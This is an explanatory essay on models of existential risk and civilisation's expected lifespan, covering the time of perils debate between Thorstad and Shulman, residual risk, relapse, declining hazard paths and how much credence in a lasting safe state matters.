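# Whether civilisation can reach a lasting safe state, and how much credence that needs

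## What counts as a lasting safe state

Estimates of how long human civilisation has left differ by a factor of a million or more. Most of the difference comes from whether one assumes that the risk of civilisation ending will stay near its current level or fall to a very low level and remain there.

If the risk of existential catastrophe were 20% in every century, without end, civilisation could expect to last about four more centuries, as the philosopher David Thorstad calculated in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Thorstad chose 20% as a round number close to published guesses. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six per century for ever, civilisation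 could expect to last five more centuries. Yet Ord also writes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that a civilisation able to spread beyond it could have trillions. He presents these longer futures as possibilities, not forecasts. Still, anyone who accepts the one-in-six figure and gives the longer futures serious weight must believe that the risk might fall a very long way and stay low.

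### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that only premature extinction can count, since humanity will eventually go extinct whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is also not a disaster in itself if successors with similar intelligence and capacity for well-being carry on. Greaves gives three examples of permanent loss without extinction: a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, a world tyranny that never ends, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Calculations of how long civilisation will last usually count only extinction. Thorstad's basic model does this, which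 keeps the arithmetic simple.

The risk per century, r, is the probability that civilisation ends in a given century if it has lasted until then. If r is 20% in the thirtieth century from now, the chance that civilisation ends in that century is less than 20%, because it probably won't last that long. The survival probability is the chance of reaching a given century, found by multiplying together the chances of surviving each century before it. At a constant risk of 20%, it is 0.8 after one century, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten.

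Expected length is the probability-weighted average of how many more centuries civilisation lasts. With a constant r it equals (1 − r)/r: one century at 50%, four at 20%, 99 at 1%, 999 at 0.1%. (Some writers give 100 centuries rather than 99 for a 1% risk. They are counting the century in which the end comes.)

Civilisation is in a safe state if the risk per century is very low and stays low. The risk that remains in that state is the residual risk. The credence in the safe state, written p, is the probability a person gives to civilisation ever reaching one. Nobody has a sample of other civilisations to count, so p can only be a judgement about the evidence.

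It is easy to confuse p with the chance of reaching safety *if* civilisation first survives the dangerous years. Someone might be certain that any civilisation that survives ten centuries at 20% risk per century will reach safety. Their p would still be only about 11%, because that is the chance of surviving all ten centuries.

### Low total risk

Ord calls the safe state existential security, a place where existential risk is low and stays low. The entry *Existential security* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as a stable state of negligible existential risk. According to the entry, humanity reaches this state by dealing with the most pressing risks, which preserves its potential, and by virtually eliminating later ones, which protects that potential.

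Ord thinks that existential risk held at 1% per century would be too high, because humanity would then last only another 100 centuries or so on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. He proposes that we keep lowering the risk, but not that we aim for zero, which he thinks is impossible and perhaps harmful to attempt. If each century's risk were a tenth smaller than the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%, however many centuries went by. Ord compares this to living within a budget, because humanity can take only a limited amount of risk over its entire future.

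The researcher Michael Aird pointed out, a few months after the book appeared, that risk need not keep falling for ever, although the wording above seems to require it if read literally. Only the total risk over all time has to be low, and a constant risk can meet that condition if it is tiny and the future has an end. For example, if some outer limit, such as the death of the last stars, arrives in a trillion years, and humanity holds its risk at 1 in 100 trillion per year until then, the total risk is about 1%.

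Aird's example depends on its outer time limit. Without one, any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe practically certain in the end. Even a rate that sounds negligible can therefore be unsafe over a long enough period. Thomas Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, uses a risk of 1 in a million per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, is about 1 in 22,000.

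A civilisation with that same risk still has an expected length of about a million centuries, or 100 million years, some 250,000 times longer than the four centuries at the start. Such a state falls far short of Aird's test when applied to a billion years, even though it greatly increases expected length. Phrases like "near zero" hide the difference between these two standards, so it is better to give the residual risk as a number and say how long it is supposed to hold.

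### What a safe state is not

A safe state need not be a good one. A world tyranny with total surveillance and no rivals might be very hard to destroy. On the broad definition of existential catastrophe, such a regime would itself be a catastrophe if it were permanent, and Ord would not call it existential security. If only extinction counts, however, it would be a long and successful future. Sittler separates survival from welfare by writing the value of each future period as the probability of reaching it, multiplied by the number of beings alive in it and how well their lives go. Under the tyranny, the probability of survival would be high, but lives would go badly, perhaps so badly that their value would be negative.

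The general worry is lock-in, a state in which institutions or values, good or bad, persist for an extremely long time once established. Whatever makes a safe state last could also make a bad one last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related argument against treating the reduction of existential risk as the only thing that matters for the long term. That exclusive focus would make sense if likely futures fell into two sharply separate classes of value, but the paper argues that many actions can substantially change the long-term future in other ways. A calculation of expected length can't settle that dispute because it measures only length.

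People also confuse technological maturity with safety. Ord defines maturity, in unpublished work that Sittler quotes, as having developed all the major feasible technologies and "survived their creation and utilisation by society". Such a civilisation has no more dangerous inventions ahead of it, which is a reason to expect less risk. But the old inventions still exist, and surviving their first use does not guarantee surviving their use in every later century. A civilisation might also become safe well before maturity if it found a reliable way to control what it invents.

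Thorstad has also raised the possibility of a lull, in which risk might fall ten-thousandfold within a couple of centuries, stay low for a while, and then occasionally flare up to about its present level. If risk fell permanently from 20% to 0.002% per century, civilisation's expected length would be about 50,000 centuries. If risk instead returned to 20% every fiftieth century and stayed at 0.002% in the others, the expected length would be about 248 centuries, which is more than 99% shorter even though risk would be very low 98% of the time.

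People living through the calm could not easily tell which of these two worlds they were in. Greaves notes the same difficulty with catastrophes, since someone writing just after a totalitarian takeover that looked permanent could not be certain that it was. Whether a state lasts depends on the future, so even very good evidence of present safety is not enough to show that the state is lasting. That also requires an argument for why the safety should hold.

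### Judging a proposed safe state

Any claim that some development would make civilisation safe should come with answers to four questions.

- Which hazards does it cover? Thorstad reports Ord's estimates for the next century as 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and 1 in 6 for everything together. A proposal that abolished every natural hazard would therefore leave the total almost exactly where it was. Hazards that nobody has invented yet belong on the list as well.
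- How low is the residual risk? The researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks a safe state more likely than not, does give a figure. In the discussion of the online essay *The discount rate is not zero*, he put it at around 1 in a million per century, the order of magnitude he assigns to encounters with alien civilisations. He left out divine intervention and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone might switch off.
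- How long does it last? Suppose new institutions removed all risk for ten centuries and then collapsed, and risk went back to 20%. Expected length would rise from four centuries to fourteen. That is an enormous achievement by ordinary standards, but it adds exactly the ten centuries and nothing more. A safe state of the kind that would yield millions of years has to last for something like millions of years.
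- What could end it? *The discount rate is not zero* names three pressures that keep risk up: old threats linger, people go on creating new ones, and dangerous capabilities become easier to obtain. A safe state needs an answer to all three for as long as it lasts. It is not enough to have dealt with them once.

Proposals most often skip the third and fourth questions. It is fairly easy to describe a technology that would block a particular danger, but much harder to explain why the protection would still work a million years later.

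### How the question arose

The usual name for the hopeful view, "the time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined that on many worlds, intelligent creatures discover that nature has laws and use them to build devices that can alter a planet. Some civilisations place limits on what may be done and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. He was struck that the same technology had made humans able both to wipe themselves out and to leave Earth, all within a few centuries of the planet's 4.5-billion-year history. He thought self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect the species, and that our long-term prospects were bright if we could survive the short term. But he said he did not know whether the destructive technologies would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it.

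The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity, if it acted wisely in those centuries, would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, says that Parfit's written work asserts the importance of the present without discussing arguments for or against it. MacAskill adds that the time of perils view depends on extinction risk not staying high indefinitely. If it did, we should not expect a very long future, and we would lose the grounds for thinking that reducing the risk is enormously valuable.

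The mathematics came from Ord, who built simple models of risk reduction but did not publish them at the time. Sittler's manuscript started from these models and added, among other things, a version in which some event permanently lowers the risk from one level to another. That event is, in effect, the entry into a safe state. The manuscript also circulates as Adamczewski (2017), which is why later writers refer to the Ord–Adamczewski model.

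In March 2022 Thorstad circulated the paper that gave the time of perils hypothesis its working definition: the danger stays high for a few more centuries, then falls to a low level if humanity survives them. The length of the perilous period is N, the number of high-risk centuries. He used the models to argue that people who think present risk is high need this hypothesis if they also want to claim astronomical value for reducing it, and that the hypothesis is probably false. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a revised version, *High risk, low reward*, in 2023, in which he wrote somewhat more mildly that the hypothesis "is not well supported".

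Shulman posted *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022) online on 2 September 2022. He was replying to an essay written for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism, not to Thorstad. The essay argued that the risk of catastrophe will stay positive over the long term, and calculated that humanity can expect another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.2% per century. Shulman replied that the risk quite likely approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He put the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%, and added that the essay's conclusion needed more than 99% confidence that no such state would ever come.

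Later work has mostly refined the models. Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends them to more complicated patterns of risk and to efforts whose effects last for different lengths of time. The disagreement between Shulman and Thorstad is harder to resolve this way. Thorstad accepts that a short perilous period followed by very low risk would make the future long, but he doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect that pattern.

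## How to work out expected length from a path of risk

A path of risk is a list of the risk in each century to come. For any path, the expected length is the sum of the probabilities that civilisation survives to the end of each century, because each century contributes one century of life multiplied by that probability. If risk were 20% for three centuries and 100% in the fourth, the survival probabilities for the first three would be 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, and the expected length would be their sum, just under two centuries.

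Shulman and Thorstad could agree on the first few entries in the list and still disagree enormously about expected length, because most of that length can come from later entries.

### The same risk in every century

With a constant risk r there is a shortcut. Civilisation survives the first century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it has gained one century and faces exactly the prospect it faced at the start. So the expected length E satisfies E = (1 − r)(1 + E), which rearranges to

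E = (1 − r)/r.

This formula gives the four centuries at 20% risk and the 99 at 1%. *High risk, low reward* uses the same sum and assigns each century a fixed value.

Surviving does not make a civilisation like this safer. After ten centuries at 20% risk per century, it can still expect only four more. The average survival time is longer than the typical one because a few very long runs pull it up. At 1% per century, the average is 99 centuries, but half of such civilisations would be gone within 69.

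The forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* argues for a constant positive rate of risk in the long run. It starts from a present risk of 1 in 1,087 per year, or roughly 1 in 10 per century, and judges it unrealistic to think that the present is more than ten times as dangerous as normal. That gives a long-run risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1% per century. The essay assumes that the present risk holds for 100 years, falls over the next 100, and then stays at the long-run rate for ever. The result is an expected length of 8,200 years, in which about a trillion more people would live. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would give 10,000 years, but the essay's figure is lower because civilisation might not survive the first two centuries, when the risk is higher.

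The essay argues that three pressures will keep the rate from falling to zero: lingering threats, new threats and falling barriers to access. An AI system that is safe when built, for instance, might later go wrong or fall into the wrong hands, and gene editing has made it cheaper and easier to engineer a pathogen. The author accepts that some risks can shrink. Better detection and deflection might make the risk from asteroids negligible, and norms and institutions have already reduced the danger of nuclear war since the height of the Cold War. But all three pressures concern threats that people make, which account for nearly all of the present risk on most estimates.

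These are decent reasons to expect some risk to remain, but much weaker reasons to expect 1% per century, and the figure of 8,200 years depends on that 1%. The 1% comes from the judgement that the present is at most ten times as dangerous as normal. If the present were a thousand times as dangerous as normal, the same method would give several hundred thousand years. A factor of that size is not absurd, since on Ord's estimates the coming century is more than a thousand times as dangerous as one in which humanity faced only natural hazards. A fair reply is that nobody can uninvent the technologies responsible, but then the argument needs to be about how well people can control them.

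The essay also treats the constant rate as an average of unpredictable fluctuations. This matters little if risk fluctuates around one level, but a great deal if we don't know which level it will settle at, because most of the expected length then comes from the lowest plausible levels.

### A fixed number of dangerous centuries

Suppose instead that risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a residual risk, written q. This is the time of perils hypothesis in its simplest form. Civilisation reaches the safe state with probability (1 − r)^N, and expected length becomes

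E = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − q)/q.

The first part is the expected number of dangerous centuries that civilisation survives, which is at most four when r is 20%. The second part is the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the expected length of life there, and it can be as large as one likes if q is small enough. The table gives the total in centuries, with r fixed at 20%.

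| Residual risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 35 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 641 | 330 | 111 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 3,279 | 1,077 | 119 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 640,001 | 327,682 | 107,378 | 11,533 | 18 |

The table illustrates Thorstad's two conditions for a long future, which are that the dangerous period must be short and the risk afterwards must be very low. It also shows that, at 20% risk per century, about ten more dangerous centuries cancel out a tenfold cut in residual risk. A safe state that arrives in fifty centuries adds almost nothing in expectation, even at Shulman's figure of one in a million, because civilisation has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving until then.

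*High risk, low reward* describes the formula as a weighted average of a safe world and a world stuck in danger for ever. The algebra is right, but the four centuries in the formula are the expected length of civilisation in a hypothetical world where the danger never ends, not the average for civilisations that fail to reach safety. With N = 2, a civilisation that fails has completed either one century or none, and the average is less than half a century.

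In this model, if risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving three dangerous centuries is 51%, and the chance of surviving four is 41%. So anyone who accepts the 20% and also puts the chance of reaching safety above one half, as Shulman does, must expect the dangerous period to last no more than three centuries to be consistent. Ord's risk estimate of one in six gives the same limit.

### A race between two exits

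Nobody knows the date on which safety would arrive, and it may not have one. Perhaps what civilisation has each century is a chance of finding its way into a safe state. Call that chance s, for a civilisation that has survived the century. There are then three possibilities in any century:

- Civilisation ends, with probability r.
- It survives and enters the safe state, with probability (1 − r)s.
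- It survives but remains in danger, with probability (1 − r)(1 − s), and is back where it started.

The credence in the safe state, p, is the chance of entering it straight away plus the chance of remaining in danger and entering it later:

p = (1 − r)s + (1 − r)(1 − s)p.

Collecting the terms in p gives

p = (1 − r)s / [1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)].

The denominator is the chance that civilisation either ends or becomes safe in a given century. If r and s are both 20%, civilisation has a 20% chance of ending in each century, a 16% chance of becoming safe and a 64% chance of carrying on in danger. The chance that it becomes safe before it ends, p, is therefore 16/36, or 44%. With r still at 20%, p falls to 17% if s is 5%, and to 4% if s is 1%.

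A small s does little to prolong the race, because extinction ends it soon anyway. The race lasts 2.8 centuries on average when s is 20% and 4.8 when s is 1%. p depends on how s compares with r, so a civilisation facing little danger can move slowly towards safety and still have a reasonable chance of reaching it. If s and r are both 1%, p is almost 50%, although the outcome might take fifty centuries to arrive.

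For p to exceed one half, s must be greater than r/(1 − r), which is 25% per century when r is 20%. In this model, someone who accepts a risk that high and agrees with Shulman's "more likely than not" must therefore put s above 25%. For p to be only 1% at the same r, s would have to be about 0.25% per century, or one chance in 400. The model turns the disagreement into a definite question about how often a civilisation like ours, having survived another century, would find a way to make itself lastingly safe.

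Shulman's original comment contains an informal version of the race. He wrote that the world is likely to end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does". On this view, the world keeps moving from one arrangement to another because unstable ones, by definition, don't last. If it ever reaches one that can sustain itself, it stays there. Given enough time and no risk of extinction, even a very small s would make reaching such an arrangement certain.

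When extinction is possible, the argument shows only that the world will settle into some stable state, which could be extinction. It could also be a state in which civilisation survives but isn't safe. For example, a set of institutions might preserve itself indefinitely while leaving a 1% risk of catastrophe in every century, and civilisation would then last about 99 more centuries on average. The world has to reach a stable state with very low risk before it goes extinct. The conclusion depends on Shulman's separate reasons for expecting that, which mostly concern advanced technology.

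The formula also assumes that r and s are fixed and independent, which is probably false. Suppose no route to safety exists for the first three centuries, and s is 20% from then on. Civilisation must first survive those three centuries, so p drops from 44% to 23%. Or suppose the technology that opens the route is dangerous, so that r is 40% while s is 20%. Then p is also 23%, so an advance that makes safety possible may still leave it unlikely.

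### Falling out of the safe state

The most important assumption in the race is that civilisation never leaves the safe state once it enters it.

Suppose that it can, and that in each century of safety civilisation has a 1% chance of returning to the old dangerous conditions, with r and s both at 20% again. To be generous, suppose too that nothing can destroy it while it is safe. Each period of safety then lasts 100 centuries on average. After each return to danger, civilisation has a 44% chance of becoming safe again. The average number of safe periods, including the first, is therefore 1 + 0.44 + 0.44² and so on, which comes to 1.8. A civilisation that has just become safe can expect about 180 centuries of safety.

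A civilisation still in danger, like ours, has only a 44% chance of reaching its first stay in safety, so its expected time there is about 80 centuries. It can also expect to live through four dangerous centuries, the same number as under a constant risk of 20%, because it can still be destroyed only in a dangerous century. The total is 84 centuries, or 8,400 years.

That is almost exactly the essay's 8,200 years, though the match is a coincidence. Someone could grant Shulman a 44% chance of reaching a state with no residual risk and still expect the short future he was arguing against, if that state fails about once every 10,000 years. The essay's three pressures fit this picture at least as well as they fit a constant rate, because a new invention, or an old one that has become too easy to make, might end a long period of safety.

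Looking only at residual risk can hide the problem. In this example, the risk of extinction in any safe century is zero, yet civilisation in the safe state faces an effective extinction risk of 0.56% per century. This is the 1% chance of falling back multiplied by the 56% chance that the fall ends in extinction. Since the residual risk is already zero, only making falls rarer or recovery more likely would help. If the chance of a fall were 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected length would rise from 180 centuries to 18,000. If the chance of a fall stayed at 1% but civilisation recovered from 90% of falls, the expected length would be 1,000 centuries, and with recovery from 99% it would be 10,000.

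Relapses do this much damage because they can go on happening for ever, and a limited number would do far less. Suppose civilisation faces three dangerous periods, each two centuries long with a risk of 20% per century, and that after the third the risk falls permanently to one in a million per century. The chance of surviving all six dangerous centuries is 26%, and the expected length is still about 262,000 centuries, even without counting the calm time between the dangerous periods. So a critic of the safe state has to argue that dangers will keep returning, at a rate that doesn't fall towards zero.

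### Risk that keeps falling

The rate of danger might fall towards zero gradually, without any moment at which civilisation becomes safe. Each century would be a little less dangerous than the one before, perhaps because richer societies spend more on safety. Would civilisation then have any chance of lasting for ever?

Whether civilisation has any chance of surviving for ever depends on the sum of the risks of all future centuries. If the sum is finite and no single century brings certain extinction, the chance is positive. If the sum is infinite, the chance is zero. The sum isn't a probability and can be much larger than 1. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) works in continuous time, where the sum becomes the area under a curve, and calls it cumulative risk.

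The chance of surviving a century with risk x is 1 − x, which is never more than e^(−x). The chance of surviving every century is the product of these chances, so it is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum is infinite, this chance is zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half. The chance that any of those later dangers strikes is then at most one half, so a civilisation that reaches that point has at least an even chance of surviving everything afterwards. It also has a positive chance of getting that far.

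A constant risk therefore makes catastrophe certain eventually, because adding the same positive number forever gives infinity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Risk may well have been lower then, but the world would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the century repeated often enough, a catastrophe would presumably occur.

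If the risk is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on through the squares, the risks add up to about 0.64. The survival probability is 3/4 after one century, 2/3 after two, 5/8 after three and about 55% after ten. It keeps falling, but ever more slowly, towards a limit of exactly 1/2. This is because each century's chance of survival can be split into two factors: 1 − 1/4 is (1/2)(3/2), 1 − 1/9 is (2/3)(4/3), and 1 − 1/16 is (3/4)(5/4). When these are multiplied together, nearly everything except the first 1/2 cancels. Civilisation therefore has a 50% chance of lasting for ever, so its expected length is infinite.

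Risk could instead fall more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t, from 1/5 in the first century to 1/6 in the second, 1/7 in the third and so on. It still approaches zero, but these fractions sum to infinity, so extinction is certain. The survival probability after T centuries is 4/(T + 4), which reaches one half after four centuries. But the expected length is infinite here too, because the survival probabilities also sum to infinity.

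The average can be infinite even when extinction is certain, because the rare long runs are long enough to outweigh their rarity. If risks fall like c/t, where c is a positive constant, extinction is certain whatever the value of c, but expected length is infinite if c is 1 or less and finite if c is greater than 1. With c = 2 and the same 20% start, the risks are 2/10, 2/11, 2/12 and so on, and the expected length is only eight centuries. For the first few centuries, people could hardly tell this path from the one with infinite expected length.

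A civilisation can have an infinite expected length and still be unlikely to last long. Suppose the future has an outer limit of a billion years, or ten million centuries. Under the path that begins 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, expected length within that limit is about 58 centuries. Under the path that begins 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, it is about five million centuries. Both averages are infinite if time has no end, but only the second path gives a long future in the ordinary sense. Where the average is infinite, the probability of surviving to a stated date is much more informative.

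Risks of the form c/t are familiar from the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. Cook (2012), in *the lindy effect*, points out that c/t is the failure rate of a Pareto distribution, a standard model of quantities with very large extremes. In *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, Cook calculates that under this distribution, something that has survived to age b has an expected total life of bc/(c − 1) if c is greater than 1, and an infinite one otherwise. The appendix to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might persist, argues the converse, that if expected remaining life is proportional to present age, lifetimes must follow a power law whose exponent corresponds to c above 1. For example, if we expect something to last as long again as it already has, then c = 2.

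A pattern like this need not mean that the world is getting safer. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it arises even if the true risk is constant or rising, so long as people are uncertain how large the risk is. Suppose the risk per century is constant but could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Averaged over those possibilities, the chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second for a civilisation that has survived the first, then 1/4, and so on. The chance falls because civilisations with high risk mostly die early, so a survivor is probably one whose risk was low all along. A forecaster may therefore be right to lower their estimate of risk with every century survived, even if nobody has made the world safer.

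In a forum reply to a critic, Thorstad wrote that in most models, escaping eventual extinction requires risk to keep falling indefinitely at an exponential rate or faster, and the rate of decline to be "fast". This is a stronger condition than is needed for *some* chance of surviving for ever. When risk falls exponentially or faster, it falls by at least a fixed percentage each century. The path 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on doesn't do this, since each drop is proportionally smaller than the last, but it still leaves a 50% chance of surviving for ever.

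Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a family of slower declines in risk that also pass the test. In their example, dangerous technology raises risk in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures lower it in proportion to (1 + t)^(−2). Net risk is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2), so cumulative risk is finite whenever k is less than 1. Cumulative risk can therefore stay finite even as technology becomes steadily more dangerous, provided that safety measures improve quickly enough.

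But Thorstad is right about his second requirement, that risk must fall quickly. In the same example, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14%. If k is 0.9, cumulative risk is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Exponential decline can also be too slow. If risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each century, civilisation has a 12% chance of lasting for ever. If it falls by a hundredth each century, the chance is less than one in a billion.

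## How much credence in a safe state is enough

Each calculation so far follows a single path of risk. Someone who doesn't know which path civilisation is on has to average over several, and Shulman's argument is about that average. He gives a safe state more than 50% credence, and believes Ord does too. At that credence, he wrote, civilisation's life expectancy is almost as long on a log scale as it would be if a safe state were certain. He thought the essay needed "99%+++" confidence against a safe state. His reasons for expecting safety need separate examination, but the arithmetic can be checked without them.

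Suppose that civilisation can expect four more centuries if it never becomes safe, as at a constant risk of 20%, and 1/q centuries if it does, where q is the residual risk. With a credence p in the safe state, the expected length is then roughly

E ≈ (1 − p) × 4 + p × (1/q).

This simplifies the exact formulas above, but the differences don't matter at this scale.

At Shulman's residual risk of one in a million per century, a credence of 100% in a safe state gives an expected 1,000,000 centuries, 50% gives about 500,000, and 1% gives about 10,000. On a log scale, which counts multiplications by ten, going from four centuries to a million takes about 5.4 steps. A credence of 50% covers 5.1 of those steps, so Shulman's claim is correct, and even a credence of 1% covers 3.4.

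The log scale suits his dispute, which was between estimates of thousands of years and many millions. It is less suitable for anyone who thinks each future century counts as much as the last, because it makes large differences look small. For example, cutting p from 50% to 1% removes 98% of the expected length.

At Shulman's residual risk, "99%+++" is about right. If we accept the essay's 8,200 years for every future without a safe state, a credence of 0.008% in Shulman's safe state, about 1 in 12,000, would double the expected length. At 1%, the expected length is about a million years, more than a hundred times the essay's figure. Defending 8,200 years to within a factor of two requires being more than 99.99% sure that no such state will ever arrive.

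However, much of this comes from assuming a risk of one in a million. If the safest state civilisation could reach still carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, doubling the essay's figure would take a credence of about 9% in reaching that state. Someone who was 91% confident that no safe state would come, which is not an outlandish level of confidence, could then defend 8,200 years as roughly correct.

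### The credence needed for a given length

Turning the formula round gives the credence needed for a target expected length of T centuries:

p = (T − 4) / (1/q − 4).

The table gives this credence for four targets and four levels of residual risk per century. "Out of reach" means that the expected length would fall short of the target even if civilisation were certain to enter the safe state.

| Target for expected length | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
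|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 centuries (10,000 years) | 9.6% | 0.96% | 0.0096% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 centuries (100,000 years) | out of reach | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 centuries (1 million years) | out of reach | out of reach | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 million centuries (1 billion years) | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | 10% |

Once p/q, the credence divided by the residual risk, is much larger than four, the expected length is roughly p/q. A tenfold error in the residual risk then distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the credence. But p can't exceed 100%, so someone who already gives 50% can at most double the estimate by becoming more confident. The residual risk can be arbitrarily close to zero, and people's guesses about it can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

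For civilisation to last a billion years in expectation, the residual risk in the safe state must be about 1 in 10 million per century or less, however confident one is of reaching that state. With Shulman's figure for that risk, the expected length is at most 100 million years, so anyone who claims billions has to defend a lower risk than he did.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the same forum, suggests a credence of 5 or 10% that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement, but that 0.5% seemed too low. At Shulman's residual risk, credences from 0.5% to 50% give expected survival times from half a million to 50 million years. At a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, they give about 900 to about 50,000 years. It was therefore fair to question the credence,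 but the residual risk matters even more.

The same critique quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a full billion years. Surviving that long is a stricter condition than having a long average survival time. For a civilisation in the safe state to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its residual risk must be no higher than about 1 in 14 million per century.

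In the discussion under Shulman's comment, one participant suspected that misaligned AI alone might keep the risk of extinction between 1 and 5% per century, even in a world that also had aligned AI. If so, civilisation could expect to last between 19 and 99 centuries after reaching that supposedly safe world, however high p was. Shulman disagreed with the 1 to 5% estimate, and who is right about it affects civilisation's expected length far more than whether p is 40% or 60%.

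### The average and the typical case

Civilisation can have an expected length of a million years and still probably end within a few centuries. Suppose it has a 1% chance of reaching a safe state, where the residual risk is one in a million per century, and a 99% chance of facing a 20% risk every century for ever. It then has a 52% chance of surviving three more centuries, a 42% chance of surviving four, and a 98% chance of ending within twenty. The average of 10,000 centuries comes almost entirely from the 1% chance of reaching the safe state.

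The median, in the next table, is the number of full centuries that civilisation has at least an even chance of completing.

| Credence in the safe state | Median length (centuries) | Expected length (centuries) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3 | 100,000 |
| 49% | 17 | 490,000 |
| 51% | about 19,800 | 510,000 |
| 100% | about 693,000 | 1,000,000 |

As credence in a safe state rises from 49% to 51%, the expected length of civilisation's future rises by about 4%, while the median rises more than a thousandfold. Shulman's "more than 50%" is therefore a stronger claim than his argument about life expectancy needs, because it means that civilisation will *probably* last a very long time. A 1% chance of reaching a safe state is enough for a long expected future, and someone who accepted only that chance could still agree with the pessimists about what is likely to happen.

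This also explains how two people can seem to disagree when they don't. If the credence in a safe state is 1%, one can say that humanity will probably be gone within a thousand years and the other that its expected lifespan is a million years, and both will be right. The expected lifespan alone doesn't settle whether so small a chance should decide what anyone does.

### Why the lowest rate takes over

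Shulman supported his argument with a result from climate economics. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered how to value benefits centuries from now. Economists usually multiply a future benefit by a discount factor, which shrinks over time at some rate of interest, but nobody knows what that rate will be in the distant future. Weitzman argued that one should average the possible discount factors, not the rates, and proved that the effective rate then falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

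A survival probability can serve as a discount factor. In an example from Said (2018), *Hyperbolic discounting*, a promised reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of what it would be worth now. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends discounting future welfare on similar grounds, treating the discount factor as the probability that a policy makes its intended difference. Extinction is the most familiar reason a policy might not make that difference. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the idea to dangers whose rate is unknown. If a danger is constant and its rate is known, a delayed reward loses the same proportion of its value in each period, but if the rate is unknown, the effective discount rate falls as the delay grows.

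An example with two possible worlds shows why. The first has a probability of 99%, and its risk is 20% per century. The second has a probability of 1%, and its risk is one in a million per century. The people living in either world can't tell which one they are in.

The chance of surviving T centuries is 0.99 × 0.8^T + 0.01 × 0.999999^T. The first term shrinks by a fifth every century, and the second by only a millionth. The risk in the next century is the average of the risks in the two worlds, weighted by how likely each world is given that civilisation has survived so far.

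| Centuries survived | Chance of lasting this long | Chance that the world is the safe one | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 47% | 10.7% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 89% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.999998% | about 1 in a million |

By the hundredth century, only about one surviving civilisation in 50 million is in the dangerous world. The average risk therefore falls, although neither world has become safer. Ord described this effect for the Lindy pattern.

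The safe world's low probability reduces the long-run survival chance only once, by a factor of 100. After that, the chance falls by one in a million per century. Shulman called this a constant-factor penalty in place of exponential decay. Averaging the two worlds' risk rates at the start and holding the result fixed gives a risk of 19.8% per century and an expected length of about four centuries. Averaging the survival chances instead gives an expected length of about 10,000 centuries.

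The proof works the same way with any number of worlds. The effective risk at any date is the average of the possible risks, weighted by each world's share of the survivors. Each more dangerous world's share shrinks towards zero relative to the safest world's, so the safest world eventually has almost all the weight. Weitzman also let each scenario begin near today's rate and move towards its own long-run level. That fits Shulman's picture, since he did not claim that the present is safe.

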